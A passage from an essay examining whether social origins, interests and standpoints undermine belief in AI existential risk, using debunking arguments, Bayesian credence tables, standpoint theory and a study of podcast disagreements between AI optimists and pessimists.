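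Klement also describes a case in which pointing to a belief's origins is a good reply. If someone argues that a belief must be true because its truth best explains why so many people hold it, a critic can answer with a better explanation. Risk theorists sometimes argue this way by citing Turing and Good or a list of eminent signatories, on the assumption that such people would not worry without good reason. A critic who offers another explanation for their worry is answering that argument directly.

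Yudkowsky, whom the critics often have in mind, accepts much of this. In *The Genetic Fallacy* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he writes that technical arguments take priority where they exist, and that nobody should expect to settle a technical question by "sagely psychoanalyzing the personalities involved". The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but that stopped mattering once enough experiments had confirmed the structure. Where such clear-cut evidence is lacking, Yudkowsky thinks people should pay attention to where an idea came from, and should seriously doubt whatever they learned from a source they no longer trust. Experiments haven't settled the claim that AI will cause human extinction, so by his own rule its origins deserve some attention.

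### What a debunking argument needs

Korman and Locke (2021) imagine that Nysha believes what she has read in a book about Namibia, then learns that the author had no contact with the country and made everything up. She should give up her belief, because this discovery removes her support for it, even though it doesn't make the opposite more likely. Philosophers call such a discovery an undercutting defeater.

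Debunking arguments try to do this to whole groups of beliefs. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, finds a common structure in examples from ethics, mathematics and religion. In simplified form, and applied to AI, it runs:

1. Explanatory premise: facts about AI do not explain why people believe that it could end humanity.
2. Epistemic premise: if so, the belief is unjustified once the believer learns this.
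3. So people who know where their fear comes from are not justified in keeping it.

The explanatory premise is much stronger than the claim that race or money has influenced the belief. The American navy paid for a great deal of oceanography during the Cold War to help it hide its submarines and find Soviet ones. Those motives explain why ocean temperatures were measured, but the readings depended on how warm the water was. Similarly, effective altruism's money may explain why someone has a job studying AI risk, while the behaviour of AI systems explains part of what that person concludes. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that he had expected machines cleverer than people to be at least 30 to 50 years away and that recent progress had changed his mind, so facts about AI clearly played some part in his belief.

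Defenders of the epistemic premise have to say what is wrong with a belief that has the wrong kind of cause. Srinivasan's *Genealogy of Belief* (2015), a handout for an Oxford seminar, sets out several answers. One is that the person would hold the belief even if it were false. This test is too strict, as an example from the philosopher Ernest Sosa shows. Someone drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of a tall building and believes that it will soon be in the basement. The person would believe this even if the bag had snagged on the way, but most people would still say that the person normally knows where the bag is.

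A second answer is that the believer could easily have been wrong, like a child who correctly guesses that 9 + 8 is 17. Srinivasan considers this the debunker's best hope but finds a problem with it. An opponent might say that a different education would have given Srinivasan different views about feminism. Srinivasan can reply that these views come from reflecting on women's experience, not from believing whatever teachers said. Whether the belief could easily have been wrong depends on which method really produced it, and there is no neutral way to decide. Critics of Bostrom might likewise say that he believed what clever people on the Extropians' mailing list believed, while he would say that he followed an argument.

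Debunkers also risk undermining their own argument. Srinivasan notes that philosophers are much more likely to accept the second test if they trained at Oxford in recent years. If beliefs with accidental social causes are unjustified, belief in the test is unjustified too. Anyone who still claims knowledge has to admit to what Srinivasan calls "genealogical luck", meaning that their history put them in a position to see the truth when other people's did not. Claiming such luck need not be arrogant. People today know that natural selection produced the appearance of design in nature, which the theologian William Paley did not know because he died before Darwin was born.

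Srinivasan's doubts are mainly about moral, religious and metaphysical beliefs, where there may be no evidence that would persuade both sides. Claims about AI are easier to settle because the two sides accept some of the same tests. In Korman's example, a teacher reads a class list and finds that all 30 students are called Sam. That would be an enormous coincidence, but the list is a good reason to believe it. Similarly, it might be a coincidence if a few people with odd social motives were right about AI, but independent evidence could still show that they were.

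### How far a suspect warning should move a reader

Suppose a reader gives a claim about AI risk a 10% chance of being true before hearing from any experts. The experts would warn about the danger 90% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Out of 1,000 claims like this one, 100 would be true, and the experts would warn about 90 of them. The other 900 would be false, and the experts would warn about 180 of those. Since 90 of the 270 claims that draw a warning are true, a reader who hears a warning should raise their estimate from 10% to 33%.

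Now suppose that a shared imaginary makes the experts warn with probability 0.6 even when there is no danger. They give 540 false warnings, and a warning raises credence only to 14%. If they would warn equally often whether or not there is danger, the reader learns nothing about the danger from their warnings.

| Chance of a warning if the claim is true | Chance of a warning if it is false | True and false warnings per 1,000 claims | Credence after a warning |
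|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 90 and 180 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 90 and 540 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 90 and 810 | 10% |

The last row shows a complete debunking. The experts' testimony no longer counts as evidence, so the reader returns to 10%, the credence they had reached on other grounds. This doesn't refute the claim. A warning could lower credence below 10% only if the experts were more likely to warn about false dangers than about real ones.

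The probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But the calculation shows that critics have to establish that the imaginary makes false alarms more common. Showing that it influences the experts isn't enough, since an imaginary that drew their attention to real dangers would make their warnings more useful.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) uses the same kind of calculation to ask whether more experts make a claim more credible. Credence rises from 33% to 69% if a second expert, as reliable as the one in the first row, independently gives the same warning, but stays at 33% if the second expert only repeats the first. Goldman proves that the second expert can add nothing even without always following the first. For example, someone who goes along with the first expert only 40% of the time adds nothing if they are just as likely to do so when the first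 is wrong as when the first is right.

*When experts disagree* (2006) objects that this principle does not hold in general. One possible exception is a follower who chose a leader carefully, because the choice is some evidence that the leader is worth following. Goldman's result still matters for petitions and surveys about AI. A hundred signatures from people who read the same blogs and attend the same conferences are weaker evidence than a hundred independent opinions, but stronger evidence than one opinion if some of the signatories looked for flaws in the argument before accepting it.

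### What a narrow group can fail to notice

Debunking arguments treat a social position as a source of error. Standpoint theorists add that some positions help people see what others miss. A cleaner, for example, has to know a good deal about how an employer lives, while the employer can get by knowing almost nothing about the cleaner. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, the theory's founders wanted research to begin with women's lived experience, especially of caring work.

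In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, the philosopher Sandra Harding (1993) argues that traditional science achieves only weak objectivity. Researchers who check one another's work can catch the biases that differ between them, but not those they all share. Harding's "strong objectivity" requires them to examine their shared assumptions as well, and to start by asking how the world looks from the lives of marginalised people. She wants science to be more objective, which she distinguishes from being neutral, because a community can be impartial about a question and still have left out everyone who would have asked a better one.

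The essay opens with a line from Donna Haraway, a historian of science trained as a biologist: "Feminist objectivity means quite simply situated knowledges." Haraway argued in 1988 that all knowledge comes from somebody in a particular place with a particular body. She called the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere the "god trick". She also rejected relativism, the view that all perspectives are equally good, because relativists claim to be everywhere at once, which makes them just as hard to hold to account. For Haraway, objectivity means saying where one is looking from and accepting criticism from people looking from somewhere else.

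In its strongest form, the argument that narrow groups miss things runs:

1. People's experience suggests hypotheses to them and makes some evidence stand out.
2. People with similar lives will tend to overlook the same hypotheses and evidence.
3. They cannot fix this by checking one another's work, since nobody checks an idea that nobody has had.
4. So a narrow group can reach poor conclusions even if every member is honest and careful.

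Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist, found that face-detection software did not register her face until she put on a white mask. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for classifying faces as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The companies' engineers could have run the same test, but the software worked on most of them. Goldman, who is not a relativist, also lists the exclusion of certain viewpoints among the biases that can make a whole field fail to gather evidence or see its significance.

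Navy-funded oceanography had gaps of this kind. The historian Naomi Oreskes has argued that scientists working for the navy learned to think of the sea mainly as something sound travels through, and neglected it as a habitat. Their data were good, but the navy's interests shaped which questions they asked.

Risk theorists could have a similar gap. Someone who has always been among those who control technology may picture the danger as a machine that stops obeying, while people who have lived under colonial rule or constant police surveillance may think first of a machine that obeys the wrong people perfectly. Both could lead to catastrophe, and some risk theorists have since begun to study how a small group could use AI to seize power. This kind of criticism adds to the list of dangers but gives no reason to think extinction is less likely, because a group that overlooks some hypotheses may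 be missing causes of extinction as well as reasons for safety.

Critics of standpoint theory ask how it can prefer any standpoint if all of them are partial. Harding answers that starting from marginalised people's lives means taking one's questions from there, and doesn't require believing whatever marginalised people say. Haraway also warned that the views of oppressed people need critical examination. Harding's answer avoids the contradiction, but it means that nobody can win an argument about AI by pointing to their social position.

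Another objection is that marginalised people disagree with one another, so they share no single standpoint. A person's experience is also evidence only about what they have experienced. Someone the police have repeatedly stopped knows things about policing that a criminologist might miss, but that knowledge has little to do with whether a training method gives a neural network the intended goal. Standpoint theory therefore seems most useful for the means premise and the priority claim, which depend on how institutions treat people.

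A further objection draws on Reichenbach's distinction between discovery and justification. Once someone has proposed a test, anybody can run it, so social position matters for discovery and not for justification. A standpoint theorist can reply that a theory looks better justified than it is if nobody has thought of the test it would fail. That is correct, and it gives risk theorists a good reason to invite outsiders in, but it doesn't show how the missing test would have turned out.

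The people who first warned about superintelligence were outsiders too. Around 2000, most AI researchers ignored the subject. Yudkowsky had no degree and Bostrom was a philosopher. Neither had a career in AI to protect, which may have made it easier for them to ask whether the field's success would be a disaster. They were unfashionable rather than oppressed, so Harding did not have people like them in mind, but their case supports her general point that insiders can share a blind spot.

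### Which parts of the risk argument depend on trust

Debunking works best against beliefs that rest on testimony or intuition. Readers can check each line of a proof, so the prover's motives don't matter. Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" if outsiders cannot tell whether it is true and "exoteric" if they can. Each step of the argument for AI existential risk contains statements of both kinds.

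| Step | What outsiders can check | What rests on testimony or intuition |
|---|---|---|
| Capability premise | Models' results on tests, and computer-checked proofs | Whether progress will extend to most tasks that confer power |
| Goal premise | The argument that skill at planning does not imply concern for people, and experiments on current models | How hard it will be to give much more capable systems the right goals |
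| Power-seeking premise | Tarsney's mathematics and Thorstad's objections | Whether real systems will resemble the agents in the mathematics |
| Means premise | Tests of hacking ability, and historical takeovers by small forces | Whether a superhuman system could defeat organised resistance |
| Priority claim | The arithmetic of expected value | The probability of extinction, and how much future people matter |

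Support for the capability premise has changed most. When Bostrom wrote about superintelligence in 2002, he had to rely largely on hardware estimates and the idea that brains are a kind of computer, so it was reasonable to ask why that idea appealed to him. Much of the support now comes from the performance of current systems, which would be the same wherever their makers came from. An explanation like Ali's could therefore weaken the premise more in 2002 than it can now.

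The means premise and the estimates of extinction risk are more vulnerable to criticism based on their social origin. When AI researchers gave a median figure of 5%, nobody could check it against the true answer, so the figure is only as reliable as their judgement. Goldman thinks that experts' track records may be an outsider's best guide, because many claims that only experts can assess at first can later be checked by anyone. Few people can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether it happens. Experts can't build a record like this by predicting human extinction, since nobody would be left to confirm a correct prediction. But shorter-term predictions, such as when models will learn to break into a well-defended computer network, can show whose judgement about AI has been good.

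Most people will never check even the items in the middle column. They can reasonably rely on others to do it, as long as those others include opponents who want to find a mistake. Debunking the risk theorists does not undermine Tarsney's mathematics if their critics have checked it too.

### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

If the dispute over AI risk were a clash between the values of different social groups, opponents should mostly disagree about what is good. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released December 2025) tested how far they do, using language models to analyse nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews, many with AI researchers and executives. The models broke each guest's argument into premises about current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values, including premises the guest had left unstated.

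The interviews contained 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk and 106 pessimistic ones. Koçak and colleagues compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. They then looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else. If people disagreed equally often about every kind of premise, the two columns of percentages below would match.

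| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of premises in the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The rest concerned definitions. One pair was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether capabilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage from a bad one. More generally, the optimists tended to describe AI as something people design, with only the drives they give it, while the pessimists tended to describe it as something that emerges from training and can surprise its makers.

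One podcast's guests are not a fair sample of opinion, and language models did most of the sorting. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but this is better evidence that the models extracted arguments correctly than that they classified disagreements correctly. The models may also have missed some values, since speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated. But an earlier project, in which experts with opposing views worked together for months and came little closer to agreement, also found that they differed more over causes and forecasts than over morals.

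These results count against the idea that pessimists and optimists simply want different futures. They do not rule out social explanations, because people's backgrounds may affect which causal claims they find plausible. Koçak and colleagues say that they studied where arguments diverge, not why people make them. Their method also probably leaves out much of the dispute between risk theorists and their critics. Someone who thinks that extinction is possible but that work on discrimination should be funded first does not contradict a pessimist about the danger. Their disagreement is largely about values.

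### Sceptics, accelerationists and the critics themselves

People who say that AI is safe have social positions too. When LeCun gave his interview, he worked for a company that was spending billions of dollars on AI. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of non-profit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The company-funded researchers may have produced this difference without lying, by choosing questions that suited the drug or giving it the benefit of the doubt.

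Discounting a sceptic's reassurance has the opposite effect on credence from discounting a pessimist's warning. Suppose sceptics have an 80% chance of calling a danger unreal if it is unreal, and a 10% chance if it is real. Their reassurance then lowers a reader's credence in the danger from 10% to 1.4%. If their employers' interests give them a 60% chance of calling the danger unreal even when it is real, credence falls only to 7.7%. A reader who discounts suspect warnings but accepts suspect reassurance will therefore end up too confident that AI is safe.

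Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, often have a more obvious interest. Marc Andreessen invests in technology companies and stands to gain if governments don't regulate them. This interest is a reason to give his confidence little weight, but not to ignore evidence that AI can find new medicines.

AI executives who warn about their own products are hard to judge. Their warnings could cost them money by bringing regulation, which makes them look sincere. But the warnings could also make them money, by making the products sound powerful or by leading to rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Because both explanations fit the same warning, an outsider should give it some weight but not much. A researcher who gives up a well-paid job to speak out is harder to accuse of marketing.

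The critics work mostly in universities, in fields that reward scholars for finding race, class or power where others have not noticed it. Some also compete with safety researchers for funding and public attention. A debunker could also ask whether these critics would find whiteness in talk of AI risk even if it had nothing to do with race. It seems Ali would, since he treats both hope and fear about superintelligence as responses to White Crisis. A reading is weak evidence if the method would produce it whatever the material. Buolamwini and Gebru's error rates are stronger evidence, because even a company that wanted a different result could repeat the test.

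A critic might claim genealogical luck, on the grounds that oppressed people can see a racial order that its beneficiaries cannot. Srinivasan has some sympathy for this claim. She is troubled when the powerful believe they are lucky in this way and use that belief to justify ruling others, but less so when Black women say that subjugation has taught them how society works. But many of the critics are professors at well-funded Western universities, so they can't all claim to be oppressed themselves.

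They could also stop debunking. Srinivasan argues that Nietzsche, Foucault and many later critics are best understood as asking what an idea does, such as whose power it protects, rather than whether it is true. She gives the example of the historian Samuel Moyn, who argues that talk of human rights has helped legitimise Western military intervention and, by focusing on basic needs, has allowed inequality to grow. The philosopher John Tasioulas objected that this blames human rights for people's imperfect attempts to put them into practice. In Srinivasan's reading, Moyn can accept that the rights are genuine, because his claim is about why talk of them became so successful.

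Critics of existential-risk discourse can argue that warnings of extinction help a few companies present themselves as the only ones fit to build AI. They would need evidence about laws, contracts and funding to support this.
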